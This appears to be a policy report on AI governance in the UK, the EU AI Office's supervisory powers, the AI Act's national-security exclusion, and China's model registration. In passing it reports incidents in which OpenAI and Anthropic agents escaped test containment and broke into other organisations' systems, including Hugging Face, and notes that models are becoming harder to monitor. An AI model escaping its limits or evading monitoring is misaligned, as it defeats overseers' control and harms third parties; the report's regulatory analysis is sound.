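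At the hearing, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the committee immediately put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials appeared last. Byrne said the officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act. His comment appears in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), which the committee issued under its new name, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

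The reorganisation has made it harder to tell which Commons committee should scrutinise the government's work on AI risk, because most committees cover a single department. Byrne's committee examines the business department and its public bodies, but AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office. Narayan, who works in both departments, is the clearest link between them.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had scrutinised the abolished science department, also pressed Narayan for answers in September. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked what rules required companies to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also called it a clear conflict of interest that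 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funder that supports AI work.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the British framework, including the absence of mandatory incident reporting. According to the report, Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, does not require evidence of safety before release, and has too few controls on training, on companies' internal use of new models and on irreversible releases. The state also has no legal right of access to models, no independent check on companies' safety claims and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The report also lists weak protection for whistleblowers and inadequate ways for victims to get redress.

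The committee praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. No minister currently has to defend a company's choice to release a model.

### Where an AI bill stands

In its manifesto for the 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". oliritchie quotes this promise in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* and urges Burnham to honour it. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to do this.

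The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the science department earlier wanted to make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not direct from day to day. Burnham has instead moved AISI to another department, the Cabinet Office, and the commitments are still voluntary.

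In April 2026 an MP asked about compulsory independent assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities. Narayan replied that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". Under this approach, the medical regulator deals with AI in medicine and the financial regulator with AI in banking. This is sensible for a faulty diagnostic tool, but it does not work for a model that escapes during testing, because the model is not yet in use and so has no regulator.

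The government's language became firmer in the autumn, but its plans became little clearer. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, though he had published a newspaper article on it. He also said that the government was still considering every kind of intervention. On 12 October he promised in a speech to "legislate wherever necessary".

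The AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) on the same day. In it, AISI offers to help developers agree on good practice and says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". AISI hopes this work could later inform formal technical standards, but companies would still be free to ignore those standards unless Parliament made them binding.

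The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October, is the closest thing to an AI law now before Parliament. It tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan has said the government is considering additions on AI, including ways to identify and report near misses and to protect against loss of control. On 30 November, days after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham promised one narrower amendment, which commits the government to review whether the bill should cover the government's own services.

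The bill mainly places duties on the organisations that an attacker might target. An energy company would have to report a serious attack by an AI agent within a day, but the agent's developer would have no such duty unless ministers add one. Governments normally reply to a Commons committee's report within two months, so a response to the ten gaps is due by about mid-January 2027.

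## How the EU AI Office supervises models with systemic risk

The EU already has most of the powers that Byrne's committee found missing in Britain. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents. It also allows the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, to examine a model without its maker's consent and to take a dangerous model off the European market.

### A part of the Commission

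The AI Office is legally part of the European Commission. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, in a passage reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, and treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office sits in DG Connect, the department for digital technology, according to TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?*. Unlike an EU agency such as ENISA, it has no legal personality, so it cannot sign a contract or go to court in its own name.

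Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise the makers of general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office, so the Office's binding decisions are the Commission's decisions. Officials draft the questions, read the replies and talk to the companies. Under the Commission's general rules, the 27 commissioners decide together, but they can empower one commissioner to decide for them or delegate routine matters to a senior official. The Act does not specify who signs which decisions, but all 27 commissioners would almost certainly decide on a fine of several billion euros.

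The commissioner in charge is Henna Virkkunen, executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Shortly before the enforcement powers began, she told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in its AI Safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The Office's five other units cover regulation and compliance, robotics research, innovation policy, health, and uses of AI for the public good.

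A lead scientific adviser supports the head of the Office. The post was still vacant when Lucilla Sioli became the first head in June 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is now the adviser. The European Commission also lists him among the 60 members of its independent scientific panel. Either the list is out of date or he holds both roles, even though the panel is supposed to be independent of the Office.

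### Which models carry systemic risk

The strictest rules apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure directly, a model is presumed to have them under Article 51 if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

Engineers estimate the number with a simple formula:

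training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Meta documented its largest Llama 3.1 model unusually openly, giving 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

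6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is almost four times the threshold and matches the figure Meta published. Training would have crossed the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through.

The threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows the size of a training run before it starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Efficient training can produce a strong model below the threshold, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. The threshold also excludes the computing power a model uses after release, which AISI's tests showed matters.

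Article 52 requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A company planning a training run may therefore have to notify the Commission long before the model is finished. The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It looks at factors such as the model's size, its training data and how many businesses use it. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

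### The duties and the Code of Practice

Every maker of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The company has to:

- test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale and use;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay";
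- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Companies generally have until 2 August 2027 to make older ones comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. Llama 3.1, the model in the example, is well above the threshold, but it came out in July 2024, so Meta still has months to comply.

Companies could interpret "assess and reduce" in Article 55 in many ways, so Article 56 provides for a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, companies that sign the Code have to consider four dangers for each model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Britain's public risk register, by contrast, has no emergency scenario for loss of control.

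A company that signs the EU's code of practice writes a safety framework stating how much risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. It then sends the Office a report on each new model, with the test results and its reasons for thinking the model is safe enough to sell. The weakness is that the company chooses the level of acceptable risk. The Office can challenge that choice, but it starts from the company's own standard and evidence.

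A company that does not sign has to show in another way that it meets Article 55. The Commission has promised signatories more trust, while non-signatories can expect more questions and have to answer them in more detail, as Christoph explains.

### From an alert to a recall

The scientific panel can start the process by sending the Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that the Commission has missed a model that belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission has to consider an alert but does not have to act on it, and it can also act without one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio.

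Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine if it still does not answer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Under Article 92, the Commission can test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do it if the documents were not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the testers can ask for the model's weights (its trained parameters), its source code and the servers it runs on, and for as much access as the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off logging so that it cannot watch what they try. With the weights, a tester could also fine-tune the model, which companies often do not let AISI do.

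Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with its duties, add safeguards or, in the most serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer commitments. The Commission can make them binding and close the matter, as it does in competition cases.

Because this sequence could take months and a model can do harm in days, the procedural rules allow interim measures. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it finds on first examination that the company has broken the Act.

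The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the safety rules, giving misleading answers, and withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1 percent for the last of these. The Commission has to take the gravity of the breach into account when it sets the fine. The company gets at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

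### What the Office has done with its powers

For the first year, companies had duties that the Office could not enforce. It relied on "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discussed with companies how the companies assessed and reduced risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" and says they would continue, or even intensify, after August 2026. They resemble AISI's regular meetings with developers, except that the Office can now use its legal powers if talking fails. The Commission has published little about what the dialogues have changed, so their value is hard to judge from outside.

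The AI Office's formal powers began on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

By early December the Office had used the first of its powers several times and had not publicly used the rest:

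| Article | Power | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | First requests on 24 August; requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
| 92 | Test a model | None announced |
| 93 | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| 101 | Fine a company | None; formal proceedings reportedly in preparation |

The date of the first requests comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, who represents AI companies in dealings with the Office. Makers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model after public release. The Commission sent separate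 requests about copyright to more than 30 companies.

The Office did not send its safety questions to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some. Such dialogue can delay enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily handed over documents after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests in October.

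The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, state whether each breach had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

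Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing" the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission was reportedly preparing its first case four months after receiving its powers, which is quick for a large regulator, but developers may still replace the models in question before it reaches a decision.

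### Models that stay inside the company

Both companies' agents escaped during testing, so the Office may lack authority over the incidents. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers cited by Constantin think this exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped.

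Virkkunen disagrees, saying "The AI Act covers the whole life cycle of these models" in an October interview reported in The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Act's text gives her view some support. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and the duty to notify can begin before training is complete. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

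The Commission's reading seems the better one for a model that the company later sells in Europe, because a duty to assess the risks of development would achieve little if it began only after development ended. The argument is much weaker for a model that the company never sells, because the duties fall on companies that put a model on the EU market. The Act's introductory recitals also exempt models used for "purely internal processes", unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. It could be unclear whether this exemption applies when a company keeps its best model secret but uses it to write the code for its public chatbot. The company's lawyers could call this an internal process, and the Commission could answer that the chatbot depends on it. No court has yet ruled on the question.

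Unreleased models could become the most serious gap in the Office's powers. AISI's directors warned Burnham that companies are using AI to build their next models, and a company may do that with a model it has no plans to release. If the company sells other models in Europe, the Office could ask about the unreleased one, but its right to test it would be doubtful. The Office's strongest power, withdrawing a model from the market, would have no effect because the model was never on the market.

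### More work for a small office

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, changed the Office's workload more than its powers, and did not change its powers over general-purpose models. The package is best known for postponing the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

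It also made the Office responsible for supervising AI systems from the same company as the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes this division for the rules on banned practices and on telling people when they are dealing with AI. A good argument for this division is that one body can examine both a model and the product built on it. But the Office now also has to check whether companies tell people they are talking to a chatbot and label deepfakes. In November 2025 it was planning to hire another 53 people for its wider role, according to Bertuzzi's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (2025).

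Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Safety unit had just over 40 people in mid-2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because lawyers and other officials outside the unit also work on these models. If the unit had to supply all 160, it would need to add about 30 people a year while competing for staff with AI companies that pay far more.

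AISI has more than twice as many technical experts as the unit has staff. It also started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

The shortage matters most for testing. A lawyer can write an information request, but it takes specialists to tell whether the answer is true. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check, for example, how much computing power a company used, which would include the figure that decides whether a model crosses the threshold.

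The Office can bring in outside experts, but few are available. The Commission also has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in the previous 12 months, and many of the best testers have. In July, Virkkunen announced a plan to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models, especially for cyber risks, "aiming to be operational by 2027" (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that ENISA was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September. The EU can do some testing now, but it gained the legal right to inspect models before much of the staff and equipment it needs to use that right was in place.

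### Whether a political body will act

The Commission has to consider more than the evidence in a case, because it also negotiates trade agreements and wants European businesses to adopt AI quickly. After it fined Google $1 billion in July under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, Donald Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A heavy fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could bring the same threat. The Office's officials cannot impose one without the approval of the commissioners, who would have to deal with the consequences for European exporters. The Office must also promote AI in Europe, which gives it a conflict of interest like Burnham's.

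The Commission denies that it is timid. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced" and "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, and that it was high time the companies got their house in order.

The European Commission's record under other laws is better evidence of how it will handle AI cases than its spokesperson's statements. It fined Google despite the risk of American retaliation. Under the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful content on large platforms, it opened proceedings against X within months and then against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. This suggests that the Commission is willing to start cases against powerful companies but slow to finish them. There is no sign so far that political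 pressure has delayed the AI cases, and a staff shortage could also explain a slow pace.

Moving the Office out of the Commission would protect it from some of this pressure. But EU case law limits how much discretion the Commission can delegate to a separate agency, and deciding whether a model is too dangerous to sell requires a lot of discretion. An agency might be more independent but still have to leave the hardest decisions to the Commission.

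The Act allows the Commission to use these powers but does not require it to. A company can challenge a fine in court, but if the Commission decides not to test or restrict a dangerous model, a hospital later attacked using the model would struggle to show that the Commission had broken any legal duty. The European Parliament can question Virkkunen about the decision, but it is unlikely to vote out the whole Commission over a single model.

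## What the EU cannot do because national security belongs to its member states

Political pressure might make the Commission hesitate to use its powers over AI companies, but on national security the EU mostly lacks such powers. A member state's intelligence service can therefore use a frontier model in ways that the AI Office has no right to examine, even though the Office supervises the model's developer.

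### What the AI Act leaves out

Article 4(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* requires the EU to respect each country's "essential State functions", which include law and order and national security. It adds that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The article has no similar clause for law and order, so EU law can regulate how the police use AI but has much less power over intelligence services.

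Article 2(3) of the AI Act (*Article 2 Scope*) leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. It also exempts AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption holds even if the system runs abroad and only its output is used in Europe, for example when an ally sends a European army an AI-generated list of suspected missile sites.

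National governments wanted a broad exclusion. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) reports that the final text followed the position of the Council, where national ministers meet. In July 2026 the EU amended other parts of Article 2 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) but left the exclusion unchanged.

The word "exclusively" matters because soldiers and civilians can use much of the same AI. A company that sells one system to both an army and a fire service has to make it comply with the Act, although the army's military use stays exempt. If an army lends its image-analysis software to a rescue team after an earthquake, even temporarily, the team has to make sure that the software complies, according to the Act's *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). An army that buys civilian software can use it for defence without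 following the Act.

The AI Act's national security exclusion depends on the purpose of the task, whatever kind of body carries it out. The European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a private operator that runs live facial recognition for an intelligence agency. The exclusion covers the operator because the purpose is national security. It does not cover a police force looking for burglars, or Europol and Frontex, the EU's own police and border agencies. If the exclusion depended on the body, a government could escape the Act by handing ordinary police work to its intelligence service.

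Some cases are still hard to classify. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether "military" in an early draft covered peacekeeping or helping other countries fight terrorism. The final version added "defence" and "national security", which probably settles both. But recital 24 treats humanitarian work as civilian, so a peacekeeping force that used one system both to detect attackers and to plan food deliveries would have to follow the Act for the deliveries.

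### Is the model exempt as well as the use?

The national security exclusion raises two questions that have different answers, though people often treat them as one: whether an intelligence service's use of AI is exempt, and whether the underlying model is exempt.

Under the Act, an AI model is a component of an AI system, which is the finished product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes recital 97, which says that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further parts, such as a user interface. The military and security exemption in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems. Two other exemptions in the same article, for scientific research and for testing before release, mention "AI systems or AI models", so the legislators evidently could have included models in the military and security exemption too.

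A general-purpose model on the EU market therefore stays under the rules for such models even if an army uses it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can put a model on the market by selling online access, offering a download or building the model into an application.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a model built only for a defence ministry. If the ministry made the model itself and never offered it to anyone else, the ministry would have a strong argument that the Act does not apply. If a company made the model and sold it to the ministry, the Act would apply under the literal wording of the exemption. The ministry could answer that Article 2(3) also protects the member states' powers over national security, and that this protection is not limited to systems. The Court of Justice has not settled the question.

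To see how the two answers fit together, suppose an American company offers a large model throughout the EU, and a European software firm builds three separate products on it.

| Customer and use | Does the Act cover the use? | Does the Act cover the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital decides which patients to treat first | Yes | Yes |
| A police force searches seized phones for evidence | Yes, with some exceptions for law enforcement | Yes |
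| An intelligence service searches intercepted messages for terrorist plots | No | Yes |

The Act bans AI systems that use only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. The ban would apply to the police force, but not to the intelligence service if it was looking for future terrorists and its purpose really was national security. If the intelligence service then lent its product to the police, the police would have to check that it complied with the Act before using it.

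Suppose the model turns out to have a dangerous fault. The AI Office can question the American company, test the model and have it taken off the market, but it cannot ask the intelligence service what the model did there or read the service's records. The service could perhaps keep using the model after a recall, because recital 24 protects security bodies' freedom to use AI for their own purposes. The Office would probably learn a great deal from the hospital but almost nothing from the intelligence service, where a failure could do more harm.

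Security customers may also want a different version of the model. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) reports that the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that the company resisted. A European defence ministry could make the same demand of a developer. The Commission does not treat every modification as a new model, so the developer's duties might well extend to the altered version, but the ministry's use of it would still fall outside the Act.

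### What the Court of Justice accepts as national security

A government cannot exempt an activity from EU law merely by calling it national security. The main case is La Quadrature du Net, which the Court of Justice decided in October 2020 together with a similar British case, Privacy International. The cases concerned national laws that required telecom companies to store data about everyone's calls and locations, or pass it to the authorities.

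The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) reports the Court's ruling that EU law forbids governments to make communications companies retain or hand over traffic and location data indiscriminately, even to protect national security, with exceptions for a country that faces a serious threat. The Court's reasoning on the scope of EU law matters more for AI. EU law does not apply when a state's own authorities protect national security without involving private companies, but it does apply when the state imposes duties on companies in a field that EU law regulates, and judges can then review what the state has done.

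The member states responded by trying to write a wider exclusion into new laws. They first tried this in 2021, in a proposed electronic privacy law, and then put almost the same words into the AI Act. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou traces this history in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). She argues that the exclusion contradicts La Quadrature du Net because it covers private companies as well as the state, and that the Court's case law ranks above the Act.

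Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, conclude more modestly from the same ruling that the treaty did not require the EU to exempt national security from the AI Act. This reading is more convincing because the Court stopped governments from escaping a law that already governed telecom companies, but did not say that every new EU law has to cover intelligence work. Legislators are normally free to give a law a narrower scope.

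The ruling still matters for AI because it defines national security for every member state. It defines it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, above all against threats such as terrorism that could seriously destabilise a country. The Court has held in other cases that road safety and the organisation of the courts do not qualify. The general and permanent risk of serious crime does not qualify either, since it belongs to public security. A government would therefore probably lose in court if it claimed that software for predicting burglaries was a national security system.

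The line is less clear for terrorism and cyber attacks, which can threaten both public and national security and are also regulated by EU law. Vogiatzoglou points out that a developer has to decide what a system is for before anyone knows which threats it will be used against. A threat can also become less urgent over time, and it is unclear when a system built to deal with it should come under the Act.

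The reasoning applies most directly to orders that a government gives to a model's maker. If a member state told a company to ignore the AI Office's questions because the army also used the company's model, the state would be imposing a duty on a private company in a field that EU law regulates, much as in La Quadrature du Net. It could still argue that some answers would expose military secrets, but it would have to justify the order rather than simply say that EU law did not apply.

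Data protection law sets another limit. If an intelligence service feeds its AI system data that a telecom company or the police collected, EU data protection law can apply even though the AI Act does not.

It is uncertain how far national courts will follow the EU Court of Justice. According to *National Security Concerns as an Exception to EU Standards on Data Protection*, France's highest administrative court held after the 2020 ruling that it had to review the EU standards against France's own understanding of its security needs. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* calls the scope of EU law in this area "unclear and convoluted". An intelligence service that wants to use AI aggressively can therefore probably find a legal argument for doing so.

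### The case for the exclusion and the case against it

Besides the treaty, supporters of the exclusion can cite the secrecy that intelligence work requires. A government would be reluctant to show an EU office how it finds spies. Recital 24 also treats international law as the better framework for armed forces, and *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* defends the exclusion partly by arguing that autonomous weapons need worldwide rules. A European rule would bind European armies but not their enemies.

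National law can fill part of the gap. A 2017 Dutch law requires the country's intelligence service to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms, requirements that Constantino and van der Linden compare to those in the AI Act. Armies also have procurement and certification standards. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that these are "de facto mandatory" for defence systems.

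But the Netherlands is one country out of 27, and Constantino and van der Linden conclude that the exclusion was a mistake. They worry about countries whose intelligence services have a questionable record. In their example, software that searches public information points to the wrong person, who is then put under surveillance and perhaps prosecuted. Secrecy makes such an error harder to find and correct. They consider international law a weak substitute because courts usually punish violations years later, if at all.

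Rights groups fear that governments will stretch the exclusion to cover borders and ordinary policing. They have some reason to, since governments have already invoked national security to avoid EU scrutiny of their use of the Pegasus spyware. Statewatch's *Cop out security exemptions in the Artificial Intelligence Act* warns that AI could make discriminatory policing appear objective. Victims still have some protection because the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU country, also applies to national security.

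Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi raises a more technical objection in Besliu's article. The Act applies to a military system once somebody puts it to civilian use, but by then regulators may be unable to find out how its makers collected the data or trained the model. This is a serious problem for software that a contractor develops in secret for an army, but a smaller one for products built on a general-purpose model already on the market, because the model's maker has to document it from the start.

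Security analysts complain of almost the opposite, that the exclusion protects armies less than it appears to. Armies buy much of their AI from companies that mainly serve civilians, so civilian rules affect what those companies make. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) describes the boundary as porous and predicts that relying on such exemptions will be "ineffective at best". Vogiatzoglou doubts that a separate product for national security would always be profitable. If companies sell everyone one product that complies with the civilian rules, the exclusion will make less difference than either side expects.

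That is plausible for ordinary software but less so for frontier models, because a developer can give one customer a less restricted version without building a new product. OpenAI and Anthropic have already switched off filters so that AISI could test their models, and could do the same for an intelligence service.

### Who has the security expertise

The EU's powers over AI companies do not let it order an intelligence service to investigate an attacker or an army to defend a power station. The member states hold most of the expertise and authority to do these things.

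| Body | What it contributes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Legal powers over the makers of general-purpose models | Its own intelligence sources, and authority over national security bodies |
| National intelligence services | Knowledge of hostile states and terrorist groups | Powers under the AI Act over the makers of models |
| National cyber agencies, such as Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI | Technical advice, and help for organisations under attack | A right under the AI Act to test a general-purpose model |
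| National AI institutes, such as France's INESIA | Research and model evaluation | Power to compel a company |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Advice, exercises and coordination between countries | Power to compel companies or governments |

ANSSI is part of the French prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, which gives it a direct link to the people who would manage a crisis. France launched INESIA in early 2025 to bring together existing experts, including ANSSI's, without creating a new legal body. INESIA is more like Britain's AISI than the EU's AI Office. Spain's AESIA, despite its similar name, is a regulator that supervises AI products under the Act.

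ENISA has had a permanent mandate since the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. It advises governments and EU institutions, organises exercises, prepares certification schemes for secure products and helps national agencies exchange information about attacks. The same law leaves national security and defence to the member states. ENISA cannot make a government share intelligence or a company hand over a model, so it spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to test models' offensive cyber abilities itself.

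The member states vary widely in what they can do. In April 2026 POLITICO asked officials from eight national cyber agencies about Mythos. Only the BSI confirmed talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Other agencies may have chosen not to disclose talks, but a company has less reason to spend time on an agency that cannot run a demanding test.

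A shortage of experts makes this worse. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the AI Office and the member states are competing for the same few people. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), 14 of the 27 member states had not named any national authority under the AI Act by the deadline. That figure covers market regulators and doesn't measure the ability of intelligence services, but a government that is late in naming a regulator may also struggle to build a team that can evaluate frontier models.

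*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that having so many authorities is an advantage, because others may compensate if one fails. Product regulators can do this reasonably well, since those in different countries can examine the same hospital software, but national security authorities are poorly placed to do so. The French authorities can offer help to a smaller country, but they cannot take over its intelligence service or decide how it should respond to a threat.

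No EU institution has the authority to track military AI systems once the EU-funded projects that develop them end, Besliu reports. The European Defence Fund has put €18 million into FaRADAI, a project on military AI that can work with little data, and €13.5 million into EU-GUARDIAN, which automates the response to cyber incidents on military networks. The Commission's spokesperson said that the fund supports research and development and "does not go further than that". The countries that use the systems can supervise them, but the EU cannot make them do it equally well.

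Information can also fail to reach the body that needs it. A small country's intelligence service might discover that a hostile state has adapted a downloadable model to find weaknesses in electricity networks. The service can warn the AI Office, but the AI Act does not oblige it to, and it may stay silent to protect its source. If the Office finds out, it can act against the model's maker, but the attackers would still have their copy. The country and its electricity companies would be responsible for protecting the network, whether or not anyone there could test the model.

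## How China's Cyberspace Administration registers and tests models

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which decides whether a chatbot can be released to the Chinese public, works for both the state and the Communist Party. The EU body that supervises AI companies has no authority over national security, but China does not separate the two responsibilities.

### One organisation with two identities

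As a state regulator, the CAC writes rules, tests models and penalises companies. It is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which directs internet policy. Xi Jinping once chaired the commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now leads it. Sheehan calls this connection "a quite direct line to real power".

A ministry or company that resists the CAC is therefore resisting officials who report to one of the Party's most senior leaders. Unlike AISI, the CAC can also block a chatbot's public release until it is satisfied with the chatbot's answers.

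Sheehan thinks the CAC's connection to the party makes it inward-looking and leaves it with little experience of discussing technical questions with foreign officials. Its AI rules grew out of its work policing the internet.

### The binding rules

The first of these rules, in March 2022, covered recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. Companies had to enter the algorithm in a CAC registry within 10 working days of launching the service. Rules on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes, imposed the same requirement later that year.

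The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services followed in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This means services that could influence what many people think or do, which in practice includes almost every public chatbot and image generator. Separate rules require companies to label AI-generated content.

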